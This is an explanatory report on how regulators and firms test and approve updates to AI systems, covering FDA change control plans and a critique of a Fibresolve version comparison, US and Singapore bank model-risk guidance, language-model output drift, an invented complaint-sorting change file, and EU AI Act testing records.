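Anthropic and OpenAI could release their updates on their own judgement. In the United States, the maker of a medical device usually has to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Asking each time is slow when the maker often retrains the device's software. A law passed in December 2022 therefore lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The maker can then make the planned changes without a new submission, as long as each passes the plan's tests. The EU AI Act has a similar rule for planned changes.

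Under such a plan, the maker both runs the tests and judges the results, so the choice of test set matters a lot. Imvaria has published the results of one update to Fibresolve, its software that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease from CT scans. The study compared the old and new versions on a locked test set, one that nobody may change or use for training.

### What a change control plan contains

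A plan has three parts. The first lists the specific changes the maker intends to make. The second is a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, including the results the change must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency issued in August 2025 to replace its December 2024 version. Its summary describes the same three parts. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that the guidance also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still need a new submission. According to a newsletter from The FDA Group, a private consultancy, the revision removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy. The recommendations below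 are from the December 2024 text, and the wording of the August version may differ.

| Subject | What the FDA recommended in December 2024 |
|---|---|
| Test data | Use data that represent the intended patients and settings, and add to or replace old data so that results reflect current patients and care |
| Separation from training | Keep the test data away from developers, and generally take them from different sites |
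| Reuse | Explain how to prevent bias if developers could learn about the test set from repeated use |
| Acceptance criteria | Fix them in advance, and compare the new version with both the original and the latest one |
| Version records | Number the plan, document every change and tell users what has changed, for example in a version history |
| Failed updates | Record the failure and do not release the change |

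Testing on data from different sites matters because patients at one hospital share its scanners and practices. Petrick, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, warn that randomly splitting one hospital's patients into training and test sets can make a model look more reliable than it will be at other hospitals.

As an exception to the rule on failed updates, the maker may run the test again if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. That is reasonable if a file was corrupted, but a company under pressure to release may find such causes too easily. An auditor should therefore ask for every run, including the failed ones.

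The guidance is not binding, but the maker must follow an approved plan. The FDA illustrates the limits of such a plan with a hypothetical hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the maker retrain the model and release it if it raises fewer false alarms and its sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original's. But if the retrained model also turns out to predict instability before it begins, the maker needs a new submission to advertise this ability, because the plan did not include it.

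### Two versions on the same 300 patients

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) scars the lungs, and its cause is unknown. Doctors have to distinguish it from more than 200 other lung diseases, some of which need different treatment. Even experts agree only moderately on whether a CT scan shows its typical pattern. If the scan doesn't settle the question, a surgeon may have to remove a piece of lung, an operation that some patients do not survive.

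Fibresolve analyses the scan and returns either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive". It cannot rule out IPF, and specialists must consider its output together with the patient's other results. The FDA authorised version 1 in 2024. On 7 November 2025, the FDA (2025) cleared a plan that allows Imvaria to change the model's architecture, add training data and use further inputs alongside the scan. Any new version must be "non-inferior" to the old one.

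Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). It combines this model's output with that of version 1. If any of the three extra inputs is missing, Fibresolve uses version 1 alone.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 300 patients from two US sites. Imvaria had already tested version 1 on these patients but had not trained either version on them. Specialists had diagnosed IPF in 83 of the patients. Sensitivity is the share of these 83 that Fibresolve flags, and specificity is the share of the other 217 that it does not flag.

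| | Patients | Version 1 correct | Version 2 correct | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With IPF (sensitivity) | 83 | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) | 3 patients |
| Without IPF (specificity) | 217 | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) | 3 patients |

Each gain is three patients, although the percentages differ. The records of 29 of the 300 patients did not include forced vital capacity, so version 2 returned version 1's output for them. The comparison therefore tests the new model on 271 patients.

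### Testing for non-inferiority

Failing to find a significant difference does not show that two versions are equally good. A non-inferiority test therefore starts from the assumption that the new version is worse by at least a fixed margin, and requires enough evidence to reject it. Fibresolve's margin is 10 percentage points. If Δ is the new version's true sensitivity minus the old version's, the test compares

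H₀: Δ ≤ −10 points

with

H₁: Δ > −10 points.

The new version passes if the whole confidence interval for Δ is above −10. Specificity has to pass the same test.

To calculate the intervals, Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues used a bootstrap. A program repeatedly drew patients from the cohort at random, allowing the same patient to appear more than once, and calculated the difference between the versions each time. After 3,000 draws, the spread of the results gave these 95% intervals:

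| | Difference | 95% confidence interval | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | +3.6 points | −1.2 to +9.1 | −10 |
| Specificity | +1.4 points | −0.5 to +3.7 | −10 |

Both intervals are well above the margin, so version 2 passes. It would also have passed with a margin of 2 points. The intervals are narrow because Imvaria tested both versions on the same patients and the results usually matched. If Imvaria had tested each version on a different group of 83 patients with IPF and got the same rates, the interval for sensitivity would have run from about −11 to +19 points, which would not have ruled out a 10-point fall.

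### Whether the margin is too wide

A true fall of 10 points in either sensitivity or specificity would be a serious loss for a diagnostic tool. A drop in sensitivity from 41% to 31% would mean Fibresolve missed about a quarter of the patients it now finds. A 10-point fall in specificity would raise the share of other patients it wrongly flags from 13% to 23%.

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that the plan based the margin on the lower end of version 1's confidence interval. For sensitivity, that interval runs from 31.0% to 51.7%, so its lower end is 10 points below the measured 41.0%. But the width of the interval depends mainly on how many patients Imvaria tested. Testing four times as many would have made it about half as wide and reduced the margin to about 5 points. The method therefore lets a company that has tested fewer patients accept a larger drop in performance. It also doesn't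 explain the margin for specificity, which is 10 points even though the interval extends only about 5 points below the estimate. The FDA asks makers to explain the clinical reasons for their acceptance criteria, and the width of an interval doesn't provide one.

The plan's second safeguard, which is stricter on this test set, requires a new version to have a sensitivity significantly above 30% and a specificity significantly above 80%. At the usual 5% significance level, the new version has to identify at least 33 of the 83 patients with IPF, one fewer than version 1 did, and correctly classify at least 184 of the other 217, four fewer than version 1. On a much larger test set, however, a version with a true sensitivity of 32% could pass both tests.

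Margins can also add up. If each new version only has to stay within 10 points of the last, performance could fall by almost 30 points over three updates. Statisticians call this "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) develops approval rules that limit the risk, though only for a constant patient population and data source. A simpler protection is to compare each version with the original as well as the previous one, as the FDA advises. For version 2 of Fibresolve, the original and previous versions are the same, so the extra comparison will matter only from version 3 onwards.

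### What p = 1.00 compares

The paper also reports a p-value of 1.00 from McNemar's test, which compares the number of cases gained with the number lost. That value would indicate no sign of a difference between the two, but the published counts suggest that the test compared something else.

The two versions gave the same output for 96.7% of the patients, so they differed on ten. Version 2 was right about six more patients overall, so it must have corrected eight of version 1's errors and made two new ones. For a split of eight to two, McNemar's test gives

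p = 2 × (1 + 10 + 45) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.11.

The reported p-value fits a comparison of the outputs themselves. Both versions flagged 63 patients. Version 1 flagged 34 with IPF and 29 without, and version 2 flagged 37 with IPF and 26 without. Because the totals are equal, five of the ten changed outputs must have gone from "Inconclusive" to "Suggestive of IPF" and five the other way, and an even split gives p = 1.00. The test therefore seems to have compared how many patients each version flags, not how often each version is right.

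An auditor should not accept that as evidence about accuracy, because the same test would still give p = 1.00 if the versions were swapped, so that the update broke eight cases and fixed two.

The correct value does not change the paper's main conclusion. At 0.11, the evidence that version 2 is better is suggestive but weak, and the paper calls the improvement modest and not statistically significant. However, its claim that age, sex and forced vital capacity must add information that the scan lacks is too strong. Eight corrected cases are too few to establish this, and version 2 also introduced a new type of model. Imvaria would have to test the new model without the extra inputs to separate the two effects.

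### Where the six extra correct answers came from

The gain in specificity, a net three patients, comes entirely from those with the least certain diagnoses. In 54 of the 217 patients without an IPF diagnosis, specialists had found a lung disease that they could not classify. In the paper's analysis without these patients, both versions have a specificity of 90.2%. The test counts all 54 as not having IPF, but some may have had it, in which case flagging them would have been correct.

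Only 137 of the 300 patients had a scan that met Fibresolve's label, which requires slices no more than 3 mm thick. Among these, version 2 found 23 of the 40 patients with IPF, up from 22, and was right about 82 of the other 97, up from 80. The other three of its six extra correct answers came from scans that customers are not supposed to submit. The paper describes the 137 as the most clinically relevant group, but reports its non-inferiority test for all 300.

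For the approved scans, version 2's specificity was 84.5% (confidence interval 76.0% to 90.4%). Its true specificity could therefore be below the 80% that the plan requires, as could version 1's.

Version 2 was also no better than version 1 at detecting early disease. Among patients whose forced vital capacity was above 75% of the normal value, both versions found only 11.8% of those with IPF.

The share of flagged patients who have IPF depends on how common the disease is among those tested. In the cohort, 28% of patients had IPF, as did 59% of those version 2 flagged. In a clinic where 10% of patients have IPF, only 29% of flagged patients would have it, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity. As Petrick and colleagues point out, a set with an unusually high share of sick patients can still measure sensitivity and specificity correctly, but a hospital cannot assume that the other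 figures will apply to its own patients.

### Old scans and old diagnoses

The scans and diagnoses date from 2005 to 2018. In its review of version 1, *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the FDA warned that the results might not apply to modern equipment. Diagnostic practice had also changed, so specialists today might label some of the same patients differently. The FDA therefore required Imvaria to study the product on modern scans after it went on sale.

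Running version 2 on the same patients does not reduce this uncertainty. The comparison between the versions is more robust, because both were tested on the same old scans and labels. If newer scanners make both versions 5 points worse, the difference between them stays the same. But version 2 processes images differently, so it could handle modern scans better or worse than version 1 does.

Unusually, surgeons had taken lung tissue from 94.7% of the patients in the cohort, which makes the diagnoses more reliable. However, doctors use Fibresolve before deciding on surgery, and the cohort includes few patients who never need it.

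The doubts about version 1 also apply to version 2, because showing that version 2 is no worse than version 1 does not resolve them. The original study compared version 1's sensitivity with that of five experts, who worked without biopsy results and had to follow strict criteria. They found only 13% of the IPF cases, so Fibresolve easily beat them. Their specificity was 96%, but the study required Fibresolve only to exceed 80%. The FDA objected that the study used a different comparison for each measure and that each choice favoured the device. It authorised version 1 anyway because it saw "a small probable benefit" when specialists review the output.

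Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues argue that testing both versions on a locked set of known cases is much more efficient than running a new clinical study for every revision, and that patients get improvements sooner. They are right about catching regressions, since a bad update would probably have shown up on these 300 patients, and recruiting new ones for each small change would take years. But a regression test cannot replace the study of modern patients, and the paper reports no results from such a study.

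### Independence and dates

One of the paper's five authors, Joshua Reicher, is Imvaria's chief executive, and the company also appears among the authors' affiliations. This does not make the results wrong, and outsiders can check much of the arithmetic from the published counts. They cannot check individual cases because the outputs are available only on request. A table with each patient's diagnosis and the output of both versions would let anyone repeat the non-inferiority test without access to the scans.

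The paper's account of when the plan was approved also differs from the FDA's. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that it was part of the original authorisation, but the FDA describes its November 2025 clearance as an update that added the plan to an already authorised device. The timing matters because a margin is fixed in advance only if it is set before anyone sees the new version's results. The submission the FDA cleared already named age, sex and lung-function tests as possible inputs, so Imvaria had at least considered version 2's design by then. The paper says that the plan specified the margin beforehand, but does not say when anyone first ran version 2 on the cohort. A run record with that date would show whether the margin was set first.

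### How repeated tests wear out a locked set

Developers can overfit to a test set without training on it or even seeing its cases. Suppose a company tries 20 equally good versions of a model. By chance, some will score higher than others on the same 300 patients. If the company keeps the best one and tries 20 variations of it, the score will probably rise again, although the product has not improved. The developers learn a little from each result about which changes suit these particular patients.

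Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated an extreme case. Four of the paper's six authors worked at the FDA. The simulation started with the best possible model, so every change made it worse. A simulated developer tried 50 changes on a test set of 100 cases, deliberately looking for ones that exploited chance patterns. After each test, the developer learned only whether the change had passed.

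The standard for approving each change allowed a 10% risk of error, but over the whole series the procedure approved at least one worse model 75% of the time. The simulation measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient with the disease than to one without it. By the end, the test indicated that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

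Most developers do not try to exploit a test set, and Fibresolve's case is much less extreme. Imvaria has reported results for two versions on its cohort, and trained both on other patients. But its developers could study version 1's results by slice thickness and other characteristics before building version 2, and the paper does not report how many unreleased versions the company tried on the same patients. The bias is probably small so far, but it could grow if Imvaria tests versions 3, 4 and 5 on the same 300 people.

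### Limiting what developers learn

One remedy is to tell developers only whether a version passed, so that they learn much less than they would from scores for each type of patient. In the simulation, though, developers saw only pass or fail results and still ended up with a worse model. The pass mark must also get stricter as the number of tests grows.

It has to rise surprisingly fast. The developer can react to each result, so there is one possible first test, two possible second tests (one after a pass and one after a fail), four possible third tests, and so on. For T tests the total is

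1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(T−1) = 2^T − 1.

A simple correction divides the allowed risk of error equally among these possibilities. Three tests give seven possibilities, so with a total risk of 10%, each has to reach a p-value of 0.1/7, or about 0.014. With 15 tests there are 32,767 possibilities, and the required p-value is about 0.000003. Hardly any real improvement could meet that standard on a few hundred patients.

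Feng and colleagues found less wasteful methods. When a change passes, its share of the allowed risk goes to later tests. Their best method also accounts for how similar successive versions are, and has the developer describe in advance how the model would be updated if nobody looked at the test results. In a second simulation, with 800 test cases and 15 tests, this method approved an average of 5.5 changes, compared with two under the simple correction, while keeping the overall risk of approving a bad change at 10%. A change control plan would be a good place to write down such a method, because the maker already has to describe future updates there.

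In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a different remedy, the "reusable holdout". A program compares the model's scores on the training data and the hidden test set. If the two are close, developers see only the training score. If they differ, developers see the test score with random noise added, which makes it hard to learn about individual cases. The method has mathematical guarantees, but Feng and colleagues note that for many uses it needs either an impractically large test set or a great deal of noise. In Fibresolve's cohort, each patient with IPF accounts for 1.2 points of sensitivity, so noise large enough to hide a few patients would also hide the whole difference between versions 1 and 2.

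### Fresh cases and an outside custodian

New cases are the most reliable remedy, because developers cannot have adapted a model to patients whose data they have never used. They also solve the problem of ageing scans and diagnoses, which statistical corrections cannot. But they are expensive to collect for an uncommon disease. To measure a sensitivity of about 45% to within 5 percentage points, Imvaria would need around 380 patients with IPF. If IPF were as common among the new cases as in the current cohort, Imvaria would have to collect almost 1,400 cases in all.

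A company can spread this cost by keeping the old set for routine regression checks and adding fresh cases for major releases. Imvaria's first fresh cases could come from the study of modern scans that the FDA required. If Imvaria ran both versions on those scans, it would learn whether version 2 is still at least as good as version 1 and how well each works on current patients.

An outside organisation can also hold the test set. The company sends its software to this custodian, which runs it and reports whether it passed, so the developers never handle the scans or the diagnoses. The custodian also logs every attempt, so a company cannot secretly test ten versions and publish only the best. The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), a publicly funded US collection, withholds some of its images from developers for independent testing.

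For Fibresolve, such an arrangement would settle several questions that the paper leaves open, including how many versions the company tried and when it first ran version 2. The registries and institutions that supplied the scans already control access to them. A custodian would still have to limit the number of attempts and keep adding recent patients.

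## Banks: test evidence for model validators and supervisors

Imvaria tested its own product and judged the result. A large bank usually divides this work among several groups, and each needs something different from a golden set.

| Group | Job | Question about the golden set |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Build and test the model | Did the change break anything? |
| Independent validators | Look for errors and limits, and judge whether the model suits its use | Would these tests have found a serious fault? |
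| Internal audit | Check whether the bank's controls are rigorous and whether staff follow them | Did the validators see every result, and did anyone act on their objections? |
| Outside supervisor | Examine how the bank manages its risks | Can the bank support its claims with records? |

US regulators call critical review of a model "effective challenge". According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the challengers need enough expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get it changed. The quality of a validation depends on its rigour, not on where the validators sit in the organisation. A separate validation department that only rereads the developers' test report therefore adds little. Internal auditors generally check whether the validation process works rather than repeat the validation.

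### The guidance now in force

The main US guidance was a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7 until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2. The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not binding, and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

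SR 26-2 covers traditional statistical models and AI, except generative and agentic AI, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. It therefore probably covers a conventional program that scores complaints by urgency, but it does not cover a language model that does the same job, even if both make the same mistakes.

Banks still have to control the risks of language models. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads the exclusion as leaving banks subject to the general expectations for risk management and governance. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the regulators also announced plans to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

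The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. In the framework, "super intelligence", a term from a recent presidential order, means what US law already called artificial intelligence, so it is not limited to systems that surpass people. The OCC (2026) advises examiners to give more weight to the consequences of a failure than to the sophistication of the technology. For example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

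The OCC's supervisory framework covers testing, documentation, suppliers and independent challenge, but sets no requirements for banks. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that some model risk principles "may be instructive" for generative AI. A bank can decide how often and how independently to validate a system based on the harm it could cause, how quickly it changes, how much its outputs vary and how much the bank relies on a supplier.

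*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that examiners had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners in September, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

### What validation involves

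SR 26-2 divides validation into three parts. Validators assess conceptual soundness by examining the model's design, assumptions, data and earlier tests. In outcomes analysis, they compare the model's outputs with what later happened. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change. Validation generally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it if the bank limits that use or monitors the model more closely.

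A golden set mostly helps with the first part and with repeated checks after a change, but it cannot replace outcomes analysis. Suppose a credit model predicts that 40 of 1,000 new borrowers will default, and 60 do. If the model were right and the defaults were independent, the number would usually fall between about 28 and 52, so 60 is a clear warning. Rerunning the model on a fixed set of old loans would give the same score as before, because their outcomes are already known.

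The validators would still have to find the cause. In a recession many borrowers default together, so the independence assumption fails. If other lenders saw a similar rise, the cause may be the economy more than a change in this bank's borrowers. The model may need adjusting either way.

Outcomes are harder to observe for a language model that sorts complaints. If it marks an urgent complaint as routine and nobody checks it, the bank has no record of the mistake. Staff therefore have to check a random sample of complaints marked routine, as well as the ones customers follow up on.

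SR 26-2 treats the frequency and scope of model changes as factors in deciding when to validate, but has no separate procedure for them. It recommends further analysis when a bank puts a model to a new use. Unlike a medical device maker with an approved change plan, a bank does not get a regulator's agreement to its test limits in advance, so it has to write its own rules for model changes.

### Singapore includes generative AI

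Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), chose a different scope. Its guidelines of 7 October 2026 apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Institutions can adjust their controls to the level of risk. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists October 2027 as the start date for the parts on oversight and risk management, and October 2028 for controls over the AI life cycle.

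The guidelines also make an institution accountable for AI that a third party develops, operates or provides, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports. A Singapore bank that buys a complaint-sorting service therefore remains responsible for it. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether more guidance on AI agents is needed, according to Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026).

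Under the broader scope, two programs are not treated differently just because one uses a language model. But neither Singapore's guidelines nor the US documents specify how many test cases a validator should use or how large a loss to accept.

### Repeatable answers in financial work

Validators also have to decide how much variation between runs to accept. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) measures this variation for five models on three financial tasks. The models answered questions about the annual reports of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, wrote SQL database queries, and summarised information for clients in a fixed format with a compulsory disclaimer.

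Each model ran each task 16 times at temperature 0 and 16 times at 0.2, for 480 runs in total. Two outputs counted as identical only if every character matched. The table gives the percentage of identical outputs at each temperature.

| Model | Questions on annual reports (0 / 0.2) | SQL (0 / 0.2) | Client summaries (0 / 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100 / 56 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Granite 3 8B | 100 / 88 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
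| Llama 3.3 70B | 75 / 56 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Mistral Medium | 56 / 25 | 100 / 100 | 88 / 88 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 13 / 13 | 13 / 31 | 13 / 13 |

Four of the five models always wrote the same SQL, but only two always gave the same answer about the annual reports, even at temperature 0. A bank therefore cannot assume that a model stable on one task will be stable on another.

Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that models with 7 to 8 billion parameters suit all regulated tasks and that the 120-billion-parameter model suits none. The study does not support this because it measured repeatability, not correctness. A program that marks every complaint "routine" would be perfectly repeatable but miss every urgent one. Sixteen identical outputs are also limited evidence of repeatability. The study's confidence interval for a score of 100% extends down to 80.6%, so almost one output in five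 could differ.

The link with size is uncertain too. Only one model had 120 billion parameters, and its output may have varied because of its design or the way its host ran it. The paper cites work by Thinking Machines Lab, which traced variation at temperature 0 to the way servers group requests and removed it with different software. If that is the main cause, a large model on suitable servers could be as repeatable as a small one. Khatchadourian and Franco both work for IBM, which makes Granite, one of the two models they rate highest.

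A bank doesn't always need identical wording from one run to the next. SR 26-2 doesn't require it, and an auditor can read a stored answer without generating it again. Variation matters more when it changes a decision, such as when the same complaint is classified as urgent on one run and routine on the next. The study also defines a measure of "factual drift", which covers changes in citations or numbers but not rewording. This is closer to what a validator needs, though it doesn't detect a model that repeats the same wrong number every time.

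### One model change, from request to rollback

The following change file is invented. A bank uses a language model to mark complaints as urgent or routine, and the supplier is about to withdraw the current version, A.

| Stage | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request, 1 September | Replace version A with version B. The supplier will withdraw A on 15 December. |
| Frozen suite | Version 3.1.0, with 60 urgent and 240 routine complaints. The 95% interval must exclude a loss of 3 points or more, and B must not lose any urgent complaint that A got right. |
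| Results by case | A passes 279 and B passes 285. B gains 11 cases and loses five, one of them urgent. |
| Exception requested | Case CT-0147, in which a relative has taken over a customer's account. B fails it in nine of ten reruns. |
| Validator's challenge | On 80 urgent complaints that the validator chose, A passes 68 and B passes 58. Change refused. |
| Revision | The developers rewrite the prompt. B now passes 284 cases in the frozen suite but still fails CT-0147. On 80 fresh validator cases, A passes 69 and B passes 68. |
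| Approval, 20 October | Approved with two conditions. Staff must read any complaint that mentions another person using the account, and must reread 200 randomly chosen "routine" complaints each week for eight weeks. |
| Rollback | Return to A and its old prompt if six or more of the 200 should have been urgent. After 15 December, staff sort all complaints by hand instead. |

In the first results, B is 2 points better on the developers' suite, with a 95% interval from about −0.6 to +4.6 points, so it easily meets the 3-point limit. The lost urgent case is the only obvious problem.

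The validator had read complaints that staff later moved from the routine queue to the urgent one. Many came from customers who did not recognise a payment but never used the word "fraud". The validator collected 80 complaints of this kind. B got 13 wrong that A had got right, and corrected three of A's errors. By McNemar's test, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time if the two versions were equally good at such complaints.

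The developers' suite contained only four of them. B's pass rate on the validator's cases was 12.5 points lower, which on four cases would mean half an extra failure on average. Hiding some of the developers' cases from them would not have helped much, because the hidden cases would have had the same gaps. Validators therefore need cases from other sources, such as complaint reviews, past incidents and the bank's written policies.

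The validator also needed a second batch of cases, because the developers had studied the 13 failures when they rewrote the prompt. On the new cases, B passed one fewer than A, failing six that A had passed and passing five that A had failed. The interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +7 points. This is not enough to show that B is as good as A on these complaints, so the approval depends on rereading live complaints.

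The rollback limit is six or more urgent complaints found in a weekly sample of 200 marked routine. Under version A, about 1% of complaints marked routine should have been urgent, or two per sample. If B is no worse, the chance of reaching the limit is about 2% in any one week and about 12% over the eight weeks. If the rate rises to 4%, each weekly sample has about an 80% chance of triggering the rollback.

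An internal auditor could later check whether the validator saw the CT-0147 failure before the approval, whether staff reread 200 complaints each week, and who reviewed the exception. The auditor would not need to decide again whether B was good enough.

### When the supplier changes the model without notice

The bank approved version B, but the supplier still controls it. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, which uses a clinical research product as its example, Zhou (2026) warns that new model versions and changes to the documents a product searches can alter its behaviour without any visible change in its code. Specifying a dated model name does not fully prevent this.

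SR 26-2 addresses a similar problem with suppliers of the models it covers. A bank may not receive the code, data or methods it would have for its own model, but it should still try to understand how the supplier's model is designed and performs, and keep comparing its results with outcomes. For a language model, the bank may learn so little about the design and training data that it has to rely much more on testing.

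The bank could rerun the frozen suite every week. By the planning formula for paired comparisons, 300 cases would usually be enough to detect a 5-point fall from a 95% pass rate, but detecting a 2-point fall would take about 930. Even a large fall could go unnoticed for several days. If the supplier changes the system on a Tuesday and the bank tests on Sundays, customers will use a version the bank hasn't tested until Sunday.

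A contract can require the supplier to give notice of changes, but this helps only if the supplier considers the change worth reporting. The bank should also store any version code that the supplier returns with each answer. If a weekly test fails, staff can find the complaints handled since the code last changed and reread them first. The supplier may change the system without changing the code, so a random sample of earlier complaints is still worth checking.

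### Rebuilding one past decision

A change file describes what the bank approved. A supervisor could ask for a "proof drill" to find out whether the bank can explain what happened to one customer. Kostakis Bouzoukas, a technology manager, proposes the drill in The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*. A team reconstructs one recent case that AI influenced, using records, within a set time and in a form that an independent reviewer can follow. He suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work.

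Bouzoukas uses a complaint that a firm wrongly treated as low priority. In the invented bank, suppose a customer wrote on 3 November that she did not recognise a $900 payment, and her complaint spent nine days in the routine queue. The file needs four things:

- **What happened:** her message, the model's output, the queue it went to and any changes by staff, all with times.
- **The system in force:** the model version, prompt and settings on 3 November, with the approval of 20 October.
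- **What the decision relied on:** the information that shaped the output and where it came from, such as the bank's definition of an urgent complaint.
- **Responsibility and follow-up:** the person in charge, the checks that staff made, the monitoring results for that week and any later changes with the reasons for them.

The bank would have scored 284 out of 300 whether or not it had kept any of these records. The drill may also show that the live system was not the one in the change file, which a test on the approved configuration would not reveal. For example, the log might show the old prompt because one group of servers had missed the update.

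The team has to work from stored outputs. If it resends the customer's message to the model and gets "urgent", the original answer may still have been different, because the output may vary or the supplier may have changed something. Sensitive details can stay behind access controls, as long as the reviewer can still trace each step.

One drill is a small sample. If 10% of a bank's cases have incomplete records, a drill on one randomly chosen case will miss the problem nine times out of ten, while 12 monthly drills have about a 72% chance of finding it. The reviewer should choose the cases, since a team that chooses its own may pick ones with good records. Bouzoukas treats a failed drill as a sign of weak controls that the organisation should repair and retest, not as proof of wrongdoing. He reports no trial of the method, so it is unclear how many banks would pass.

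A file can be complete even if the decision it records was bad. If the drill shows that the model misread the customer's message, the bank still needs to review many similar complaints to learn how often this happens. It can then add her complaint to the next version of the golden set, with "urgent" as the expected answer.

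## The EU AI Act: test records over a system's lifetime

US guidance let the invented bank choose its own test limits and decide what to record. The EU AI Act will legally require testing and much of the record-keeping for "high-risk" AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as identifying people from biometric data or ranking emergency calls (Annex III of the Act). Others are part of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as many medical devices (Annex I).

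These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

Older systems may be exempt for longer. If a provider (the company that sells a system under its own name) lawfully put at least one unit on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model under the exemption until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A provider relying on the exemption needs version records to show that the design has not changed. The rule also gives providers a reason to delay improvements that would end the exemption.

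### What the Act requires, and what a golden set can supply

| Part of the Act | Requirement | What a golden set can supply | What it cannot supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | Tests before sale, against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand | Scores to compare with the thresholds | A decision about how much risk is acceptable |
| Article 10 | Relevant and sufficiently representative test data, as free of errors as possible | The source and labelling history of each case | Knowledge of who uses the system now |
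| Article 11 and Annex IV | Up-to-date technical documentation, with dated and signed test reports | Most of the content of those reports | The reasons for design choices and metrics |
| Article 12 | Automatic logs throughout the system's life | Test cases that check whether logging works | A record of live events |
| Article 15 | Appropriate, consistent accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The accuracy of each version on the same cases | Protection against attacks that nobody has tested |
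| Article 18 | Documentation available for 10 years after the system goes on the market | Stored scores and outputs | Access to a model that its supplier has withdrawn |
| Article 72 | Collection and analysis of performance data after sale | A baseline for comparison | Data from live use |

The European Commission's text of Article 9 requires "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The Act does not define "probabilistic", but a sensible reading is that the threshold should allow for chance. Suppose the provider of a medical triage system requires the 95% confidence interval for the share of urgent cases found to lie entirely above 90%. A system that finds 94% of urgent cases fails on a test with 50 such cases, where the interval runs from 83.8% to 97.9%, but passes on a test with 500, where it runs from 91.6% to 95.8%.

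The choice of metric matters too. Suppose two versions each sort 1,000 patients, 100 of them urgent. Version A misses 10 urgent patients and raises 40 false alarms, while version B misses 40 and raises 10. Both are 95% accurate. If missing an urgent patient is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, A's errors do as much harm as 140 false alarms and B's as much as 410. *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices* (Haimerl and Reich, 2025) examined 30 papers on medical classification and found that most used metrics that ignore these differences in harm. A provider could therefore follow common scientific practice and still choose a metric that does not suit the system's purpose.

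Article 10 covers where the data came from, how people labelled them, which assumptions the provider made and which gaps remain. The test data must also reflect the places and circumstances in which people will use the system. These requirements apply to test data even if the provider trained no model, for example because it wrote the system's rules by hand. Several data sets can meet the requirements together, so a provider can use one set that mirrors normal use and another that concentrates on rare dangers, as long as it reports the scores separately.

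Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, including the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, the main characteristics of the test data, accuracy for specific groups, and changes over the system's life. It also requires test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". On a plain reading, "all" includes reports of failed tests. For a product like Fibresolve, this documentation would show how many versions the company tried and when it first ran each one.

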